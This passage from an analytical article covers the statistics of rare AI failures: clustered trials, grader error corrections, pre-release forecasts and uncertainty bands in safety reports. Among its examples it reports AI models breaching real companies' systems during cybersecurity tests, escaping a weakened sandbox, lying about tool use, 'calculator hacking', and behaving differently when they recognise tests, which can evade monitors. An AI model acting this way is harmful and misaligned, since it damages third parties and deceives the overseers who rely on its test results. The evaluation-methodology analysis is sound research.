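If the trials were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect. In the AdvBench example, the number of prompts was divided by this factor. The standard error is multiplied by its square root.

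For rare failures, the within-cluster correlation ρ is nearly equal to the chance that one trial in a cluster fails, given that another has failed. If each template causes failures either never or half the time, ρ is about 0.5. With 50 prompts per template, the design effect is then 25.5, and 100 observed failures provide about as much information as four independent ones. The relative standard error is about 50%, instead of the 10% it would be if all 100 were independent.

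Miller measured the effect on three ordinary benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The last column works backwards from the design effect, using the average cluster size:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

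DROP's 9,622 questions estimate a model's score about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would. Models often succeed and often fail on DROP, so we can't infer from this how strongly rare failures cluster.

Miller's formula estimates the correlation from the data, by multiplying the deviations from the average score for each pair of questions in a cluster. After a clean result every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero, just like the naive one. The evaluator has to assume a correlation instead. For 10,000 clean trials from 200 templates, the one-sided 95% upper limit depends heavily on that assumption:

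| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1,695 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 392 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

The middle rows are approximate, but the last row holds for any correlation. The chance that a template produces at least one failure can't be lower than the failure rate of a single trial, so if the templates are independent draws, 200 clean templates limit the rate to about 3/200, or 1.5%. If a developer reports 10,000 clean prompts but not the number of templates, readers can't tell whether the limit is 0.03% or 1.5%.

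### Three breaches in 141,006 runs

Clusters can also come from a shared fault in the test equipment. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text.

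Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000. An exact Poisson interval, which for rare events is nearly the same as Clopper-Pearson, runs from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. The calculation assumes that each run had its own small, independent chance of ending in a breach.

The report contradicts that assumption. All three incidents happened in environments from one outside partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left those environments connected to the internet. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. One of the incidents also consisted of four separate runs of the same exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's web domain. In all four, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it. The interval changes with what one counts:

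| What is counted | Count | 95% interval per 100,000 runs | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a breach | 6 | 1.6 to 9.3 | 6 |
| Incidents | 3 | 0.4 to 6.2 | 14 |
| Misconfigurations | 1 | 0.02 to 4.0 | 220 |

Counting runs gives the narrowest interval in relative terms but is the least justified method. Even the bottom row overstates the evidence, because the 141,006 runs were not all separate chances to misconfigure a network. Anthropic and its partners set up far fewer environments than that, and the number of environments would be the natural denominator for the risk of another such mistake.

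The first count of incidents was also too low. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

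Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 0.8 per 100 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the July figure. The rate is lower because the larger collection includes many transcripts in which a breach was almost impossible, not because the models had changed.

At the other extreme, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A few breaches per 100,000 runs is therefore an average over many situations where the chance is close to zero and a few where it may be above 50%. A customer can't use that average to estimate the risk on a network that reproduces one of the bad situations.

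A single run is also weak evidence about a model. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers later restarted that run from various points, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

### When nearly every flag is a false alarm

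Evaluators rarely read every output themselves. They usually rely on a grader, often another language model, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If p is the true failure rate, the share of outputs that the grader flags is

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

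Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate checks a million outputs, of which 0.01% are real failures. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless outputs, so over 99% of the flags are false alarms. The flagged rate is 1.01%, with a 95% interval from 0.99% to 1.03%. The interval is narrow and only about one percentage point from the true rate, but its centre is about 100 times that rate. Testing more outputs would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

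The same concern applies to the OpenAI deception monitor that flagged 0.17% of 100,000 answers. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1%, excellent by most standards, would account for about 100 of its 170 flags.

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It solves the equation for p:

p = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (1.0089% − 1%)/0.89, or 0.01%, which is the true failure rate. But the evaluator has to know the false-positive rate almost perfectly, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in it moves the estimate by about 11 times the true failure rate. If the false-positive rate is 1% and the evaluator believes it is 0.9%, the corrected failure rate comes out at 0.12%. If the evaluator believes it is 1.1%, the result is −0.10%.

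Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both error rates from a calibration set, a smaller sample that people have labelled by hand. Their interval includes the uncertainty from that sample. The variance of the corrected estimate has three parts, here with a for the flagged rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

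[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of outputs in the evaluation, m₀ the number of harmless outputs in the calibration set and m₁ the number of failures in it. For the example, the parts contribute as follows:

| Source of error | Sample | Standard error, percentage points | As a multiple of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 1,000,000 outputs | 0.011 | 1.1 |
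| False-positive rate | 1,000 labelled harmless outputs | 0.35 | 35 |
| Sensitivity | 100 labelled failures | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the thousand harmless outputs, and running more trials does not reduce that part. Reducing it to the size of the true rate would take about 1.25 million labelled harmless outputs, and anyone who could label that many could label the whole evaluation by hand instead of using the grader.

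*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about a different danger, that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the denominator of the correction is small. This denominator is Youden's J, a common summary of a test's quality. The grader in the example has a J of 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, so the correction can break down even for a very good grader when failures are rare.

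These limits affect published corrections even when the rates being measured are much higher. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 calibration pairs, or 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate was below 3.2%. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is a result of the arithmetic, not evidence that the true rate is tiny. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

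The correction can also leave a comparison undecided. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. Correcting each condition for the scorer's errors reduced the difference to 3.2 points, and including the uncertainty about those errors gave an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Because that interval includes zero, the calibration data did not support the direction of the uncorrected difference.

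### Missed failures and a second look

The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct the rate from a grader that flags nothing, because it then gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which the grader reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The paper concludes that a reader who has only the grader's 0% can't put any limit on the true rate. That is correct, but a reader who also knew the grader's sensitivity could set an upper limit. If there are no flags in n independent trials, then sensitivity × p is below about 3/n, where p is the true failure rate. For a grader that catches one failure in five, the upper limit on p is therefore about 15/n, five times the limit for a grader that catches every failure. Human labels are the only way to measure that sensitivity.

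False alarms, by contrast, can only make a model look worse. Dividing the upper limit on the flagged rate by the sensitivity therefore gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate, even when the false-positive rate is unknown. In the example, this limit is about 1.1%, more than 100 times the true failure rate.

Human time is better spent reading only the flagged outputs. The grader in the example flags 10,089 of the million. If reviewers judge them all correctly, they find about 90 real failures, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 per million, with a relative standard error of about 11%. This takes less than a hundredth of the labels needed to measure the false-positive rate precisely. But the reviewers have to be accurate, because if they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would count about 100 of them as failures on top of the 90 real ones.

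Sensitivity remains the weak point because estimating it requires examples of real failures, which are hard to find when failures are rare. Evaluators can provoke some with adversarial prompts, but a grader that catches 90% of blatant, provoked failures may catch far fewer of the subtle ones that occur in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different failure rate from the evaluation. However, the grader must make mistakes at the same rates in both.

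### Simulating a release

Even with perfect graders and independent trials, a test only measures the failure rate on the inputs it includes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to make test inputs as close as possible to real use, then checked their estimates against what happened after release.

The researchers pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader checks these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

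The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It excluded business customers, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to have their conversations used this way, so the results cover only part of the traffic. It tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool.

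The researchers first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team smoothed the counts with the Jeffreys prior to keep ratios finite when a behaviour never appeared. This turns zero cases in 200,000 replies into a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

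The team also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. This threshold comes from a calculation like the rule of three. The researchers assumed that in their audit they would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed a 5% total chance of missing any of up to ten new behaviours. Each behaviour may then have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires 20 expected cases. Twenty in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000.

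The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but at a million messages a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 29 times a day. The result also assumes that the audit has perfect recall, and there is little evidence for this. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, but this was only one behaviour and a relatively common one.

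### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecasts and outcomes over 60 pairs of behaviours and releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to achieve when rates vary this widely, from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and it would not fall if every forecast were too low by the same factor.

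Among disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had provoked failures in earlier models, was right in 7. In three of its six misses, that test had found no extremist content from either model, so it predicted no change. With only 13 cases, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the simulation's success rate runs from 64% to 99.8%, and it treats the cases as independent even though the same categories recur across releases.

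The forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much, and so can't use this split to decide which forecast to trust.

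| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Forecast | GPT-5.4 after release | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The average depends mostly on common behaviours. Under the study's likelihood-based score, the error on fabricated facts is penalised about 40 times as heavily as the error on extremism, although the extremism forecast was off by a larger factor.

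The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a difference of only 0.03 percentage points. If the simulation used about 200,000 replies, the forecast was based on roughly three cases, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The actual rate was eight times the upper limit of that interval.

### Where the errors came from

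Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 also answer conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between those simulated replies and the real ones must come from the simulated environment, since the conversations are of the same kind. The difference between GPT-5.4's simulated replies to these conversations and its simulated replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment measures the effect of changes in what users ask.

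The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the version in real use, and say they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later releases will show whether the fix works.

Tools are a harder problem, because an agent's actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate experiment on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses, its simulated sessions fooled a GPT-5.4 judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. Without that access, they fooled the judge 11.6% of the time.

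A change in users' conversations mattered less. Replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024 raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But the study covers only successive models in one series, and neither comparison tests a new product that people use in quite different ways.

The study validates forecasts of what the graders flag, but all these comparisons largely miss grader error because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a grader wrongly flagged 10 in 100,000 replies both times, the forecast and observed rates would agree better than the true rates do.

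### Models that recognise tests

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 uses, but recognises 99% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is one in 100,000, so 10,000 trials have a 90% chance of showing no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. More trials of the same kind would push the limit further below the true rate.

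Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are to GPT-5.2:

| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classed the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasoned about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

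Scheming tests check whether a model has hidden aims, and reward-hacking tests check whether it finds ways to score well without doing the task. The detector, a separate copy of GPT-5.2, had to answer the question directly, so the first row measures what the model can recognise when asked, not what it notices unprompted. Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one set of tests about sabotaging safety evaluations. In the other scheming tests, the share was between 0% and about 14%.

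Simulated deployment is far closer to real use than the traditional tests are, but the 0.011-point gap in the second row is still a 2.6-fold difference. Similar averages also don't rule out a difference in the few conversations where a rare failure would occur.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 breach, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

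A model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its actions. In July, Anthropic attributed the breaches to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, a claim it later called too strong. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the internet look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

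## Do uniform bands in safety reports understate uncertainty on rare failures?

System cards condense many results into a few tables and summary sentences. They often give one margin of error, or none, for results that rest on very different amounts of evidence. A uniform uncertainty band is a single margin that a report applies to all its categories, score levels or risk levels. For a rare failure, this band can be too narrow, too wide, or about right in percentage points but useless for judging whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million.

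### What system cards print

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* prints margins for its test of harmful requests, which covers a wide range of topics in the company's usage policy. The model gave a harmless response 98.76% of the time, plus or minus 0.29 points. The card also separates standard mode from extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Restated as failures, the results are:

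| Mode | Failure rate | Printed margin, percentage points | Margin ÷ failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.55% | 0.46 | 30% |
| Extended thinking | 0.94% | 0.36 | 38% |
| Both | 1.24% | 0.29 | 23% |

The margins differ between modes, so the band is not uniform. Extended thinking has the smaller margin in percentage points but the larger margin relative to its failure rate, as expected from the standard error formula.

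All three margins fit the Wald formula either as 95% margins from about 2,770 trials in each mode or as single standard errors from about 720. Without a definition of ±, readers can't tell which is meant, and this affects how they should interpret the 0.61-point difference between the two modes' failure rates. If the modes count as separate samples, the 95% margin on that difference is 0.58 points on the first reading, so extended thinking seems to help a little. On the second reading, the margin is 1.14 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

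These rows also combine all the policy areas. If ten areas split 2,770 trials equally, an area with no failures would have a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.1%, more than twice the printed 0.46 points.

*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, an online commentary, reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave harmless responses to 99.78% of such requests. It calls the test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. The failure rate had fallen from 1.24% to 0.22%, a factor of 5.6, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic updates the prompts between releases. A future model can gain at most 0.22 percentage points, but its failure rate could still be a hundred times lower. The test can't measure such a fall because it would produce too few failures. If it still had about 5,500 trials, Opus 4.5 failed about 12 times, and the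 95% interval for its failure rate is 0.11% to 0.38%.

The same commentary also reports how often models made the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them, and an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.05%. The difference is less than 0.2 percentage points, but Opus 4.5 refused nearly five times as often.

Summaries often compare failure rates in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour as comparable to that of the company's best-aligned recent models. Anthropic later wrote that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on its tests of safeguards. "Comparable" could mean that two rates differ by 0.2 points or that neither is more than twice the other, and for rare failures these are very different claims. Anthropic also added harder tests for Opus 4.6 because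 the older ones were close to saturation. Harder tests produce more failures and so allow more precise comparisons, but the failure rate then applies to harder prompts.

Some small counts appear without an interval. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.5 (2025) mentions in its summary of autonomy risks that none of 18 employees who used the model heavily believed it could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. Even if the 18 were a random sample of such employees, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share who would disagree is 15%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a later survey, about Opus 4.6, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, which METR attributed partly to the small sample and the way the survey framed its questions.

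For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used the highest score that any version of Opus 4.5 achieved during training. This is cautious, but an ordinary margin of error doesn't apply to the highest of several scores. If five versions are equally capable and their scores vary only by chance, the highest will on average be about 1.2 standard errors above the true value. Using the highest failure rate from several versions would also err on the safe side, while using the lowest would tend to understate the risk.

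### A recent test of sandbox escapes

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results for five models on a test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic had deliberately weakened a sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent works, and the models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping it. A trial counts here as a failure if the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. For 1,800 independent scenarios per model, the Wald margins would be:

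| Model | Failure rate | 95% margin, percentage points | Margin ÷ failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 2.3 | 6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 1.9 | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.8 | 25% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.8 | 26% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the margin shrinks to about a third of its size in percentage points but more than quadruples relative to the failure rate. A single margin of 2.3 points would be wide enough for all five models, but it would give Mythos 5.2 a failure rate of anywhere from 0.8% to 5.4%, while its own Clopper-Pearson interval is 2.4% to 4.0%.

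The improvement from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by 0.2 points, with a margin of about 1.2, so the test doesn't show which fails less often. Related scenarios would widen these margins, but comparing the models scenario by scenario would probably narrow the margins on differences.

### Risk levels in words

Anthropic gives its overall judgments about catastrophic risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four threats separately. The risk from models that sabotage an organisation's work is "very low but not negligible", as is the risk from models that help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. The risk from automated research is "very low". For novel chemical and biological weapons, the rating is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

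Anthropic attaches the most uncertainty to the threat it understands least, rather than applying a uniform band. But readers can't tell whether "substantial" uncertainty means a factor of three or a factor of a thousand.

A one-word risk level can also combine a best estimate with the uncertainty around it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. If more uncertainty alone can raise the level, the level works more like an upper limit than a best estimate, and readers need to know which one they are reading.

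### One margin for four categories

A hypothetical report shows what happens when a developer reuses an overall margin. In 10,000 trials, 50 fail, so the overall failure rate is 0.5% with a Wald margin of 0.14 points. The developer prints the rates for four categories and adds a note that results are accurate to within 0.14 points:

| Category | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | Range with the uniform margin | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval |
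|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 6,000 | 2 | 0.03% | 0% to 0.17% | 0.004% to 0.12% |
| Insecure code | 3,000 | 12 | 0.40% | 0.26% to 0.54% | 0.21% to 0.70% |
| Wrong medical advice | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 3.9% to 4.1% | 2.8% to 5.5% |
| Weapon instructions | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.14% | 0% to 3.6% |

The uniform margin is too wide for offensive language and too narrow for every other category. The error is worst for weapon instructions, the category that matters most, where the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3%, roughly 21 times the overall margin. To claim a limit of 0.14% there, the developer would need about 2,140 trials without a failure, but it has only 100.

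The zero failures on weapon requests don't even show that the failure rate is lower there than in the rest of the test. At the overall failure rate of 0.5%, a category with 100 trials would have no failures 61% of the time.

A problem with weapon requests would also barely show in the overall result. If three of the 100 weapon requests had succeeded, the overall rate would have been 0.53% instead of 0.50%, well within the margin. But if users make 10,000 such requests a day, a 3% failure rate means 300 sets of weapon instructions a day. A reader who trusted the uniform margin would expect at most 14.

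The 0.14-point margin is appropriate for the failure rate over the whole mix of test prompts, but the developer mistakenly applies it to smaller samples with different failure rates.

### A band that covers every score level

A uniform band can also be far too wide in the tail. Suppose a grader gives each of 10,000 outputs a harm score from 0 to 100, and the evaluator plots the share of outputs that score above each level. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a limit on how far such a curve can stray from the true one. With the constant that Pascal Massart established in 1990, the probability that the largest gap at any level exceeds ε is at most

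2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of outputs. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n.

For 10,000 outputs, ε is 1.36 percentage points. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) band extends this far above and below the observed curve at every score level. With 95% confidence it contains the whole true curve, whatever the shape of the distribution. An evaluator can therefore look at the results first, pick any score level and still rely on the band there. The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't allow this, because it covers only one level that the evaluator chose beforehand:

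| Outputs above the level | Observed share | DKW band | Clopper-Pearson interval for one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 48.6% to 51.4% | 49.0% to 51.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% to 2.4% | 0.81% to 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0% to 1.5% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.4% | 0% to 0.04% |

Covering all levels at once makes the band only about 40% wider in the middle of the distribution, but at the bottom of the table its upper limit is 37 times the Clopper-Pearson limit. The band does not separate a rate of 1% from zero, even though a single failure rules out zero.

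A DKW band has the same width everywhere, so it must be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed share varies most between samples. That variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs. If no outputs exceed a single level chosen in advance, the upper limit on the share above that level shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. A one-sided limit of 0.01% then takes 30,000 outputs, whereas narrowing the DKW band to 0.01 percentage points would take about 184 million.

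A band can cover many score levels at once without being equally wide at all of them. The evaluator could choose 20 levels in advance and calculate a one-sided 99.75% upper limit for each. The chance that any of the 20 limits is too low is then at most 5%. At a level that none of the 10,000 outputs exceeds, the limit is 0.06%, less than a twentieth of the DKW figure.

The DKW band and the reused margin of 0.14 points are both uniform, but they fail in opposite ways. The DKW band is guaranteed to hold at every score level but is much too wide in the tail. The reused margin has no guarantee for any single category. Even the DKW band applies only to the sample it was computed from, so the 100 weapon requests would need their own band of 13.6 points on either side.

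### When one margin is too narrow or too wide

For the reused margin, a short calculation shows which way it errs. Write n and p for the number of trials and the failure rate in the whole test, and n_c and p_c for those in one category. When failures are rare, the Wald formula makes the category's own margin

√[(p_c/p) × (n/n_c)]

times as large as the overall one. The overall margin is therefore too narrow in percentage points whenever p_c/p is larger than n_c/n. If a category has 1% of the trials, the overall margin is too narrow for it unless its failure rate is less than a hundredth of the overall rate. If ten categories have equal numbers of trials, the overall margin is too narrow for all those whose failure rate is above a tenth of the overall rate, which is probably most of them.

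For a category with no failures, the evaluator should compare the overall margin with the rule-of-three limit, 3/n_c, instead.

A uniform margin overstates absolute uncertainty in the remaining cases. In these cases, either the category has many trials and very few failures, like offensive language in the hypothetical report, or the developer set the width for common outcomes and applied it to rare ones, as with the DKW band.

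Even if the margin is roughly the right width in percentage points, it can also obscure how little the evaluator knows about a rare failure. For example, when an evaluator observes two failures, the highest plausible failure rate is thirty times the lowest.

Stating the margin as a factor instead of in percentage points doesn't solve this if the factor is the same for every result. A margin of a factor of two would be about right for categories with ten failures, much too narrow for those with one, too wide for those with a hundred, and meaningless for those with none. Any single margin has to be wrong for most of the results in a report that mixes common and rare failures. Test publishers calculate conditional standard errors for separate score levels for the same reason.

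### The case for simple margins

Developers have reasons to keep their tables simple. Adding an asymmetric interval to each result would make a card with hundreds of results even harder to read. Many readers also mainly want to know whether a new model is better than the last, and that comparison can be sound even when the estimates of absolute failure rates are unreliable.

OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* that it can't test a model in every possible environment, so it tracks a fixed set of tests across generations of models. In a recent study, it found that models which often reason about what a test is measuring respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The test therefore overstated these models' failure rate in real use, but models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production.

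This supports comparisons when failures are fairly common, such as the fall from 21% to 3.1% between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. It doesn't help with weapon instructions in the hypothetical report. If the old and new models both had 0 failures in 100 trials, the test couldn't rank them, and either could be many times more dangerous than the other. As for readability, "0 of 100" is shorter than "0% ± 0.14%" and contains more information.

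A more serious defence is that developers don't base claims about catastrophic risk on failure counts alone. In its February risk report, Anthropic supports its verdict on sabotage with experience of earlier models, the incentives that training creates, an alignment assessment and evidence that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. It also relies on monitoring and security measures that would limit the damage. 100 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, but a developer with this other evidence doesn't therefore believe that the risk is 3%. Printing that upper limit could lead readers to mistake it for an estimate.

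The defence depends on the other evidence, and several critics consider that evidence inadequate. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that neither capability evaluations nor auditing games currently give strong support to claims that an assessment would have caught a dangerous model. In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues more narrowly that the card is in some places more reassuring than its evidence justifies. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

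Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even for the next few months. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on those tests. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a choice it made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema adds that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

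Other evidence can justify a lower estimate than the counts alone, but readers should be able to see how much the estimate depends on it. If a developer with 100 clean trials believes that the failure rate is below one in a million, the counts support a limit of 3%, and the other evidence has to account for the remaining factor of 30,000. Readers can see this if the report gives both figures, whereas a margin of 0.14 points makes the estimate appear to rest mostly on the tests.

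### Counts, limits and scales

In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants developers to prioritize three steps: defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from statistical noise. It also asks them to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results.

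Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) asked whether a model with a higher score is better or might simply have been lucky with the questions. Its advice is sound, but for a rare failure the important question is how high the failure rate could be. An error bar that separates improvement from noise may not show this, so a report needs to include more than a margin of error.

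The simplest and most useful addition is the number of failures and trials in each category, which lets anyone calculate whichever interval they prefer. Kaur found only one harm rate with both counts among nine developer reports. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the Mythos 5.2 card in this form. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. The Clopper-Pearson intervals are 54% to 96% and 62% to 98%, so a reader can see that the two results are indistinguishable, though they would look different if reported only as 81% and 88%.

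The report also has to state what counts as one trial. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's recommendation that a model should fail a whole simulated conversation if any response is inappropriate. If each of ten responses has an independent 0.1% chance of being inappropriate, about 1% of conversations fail. A table that mixed per-response and per-conversation rates would therefore be misleading. After 1,000 clean conversations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% per conversation. Counting the same data as 10,000 responses gives a limit of 0.03% per response, but only if responses within a conversation fail independently. Prompts built from the same template may not fail independently either, so a report should give the number of templates as well as the number of prompts.

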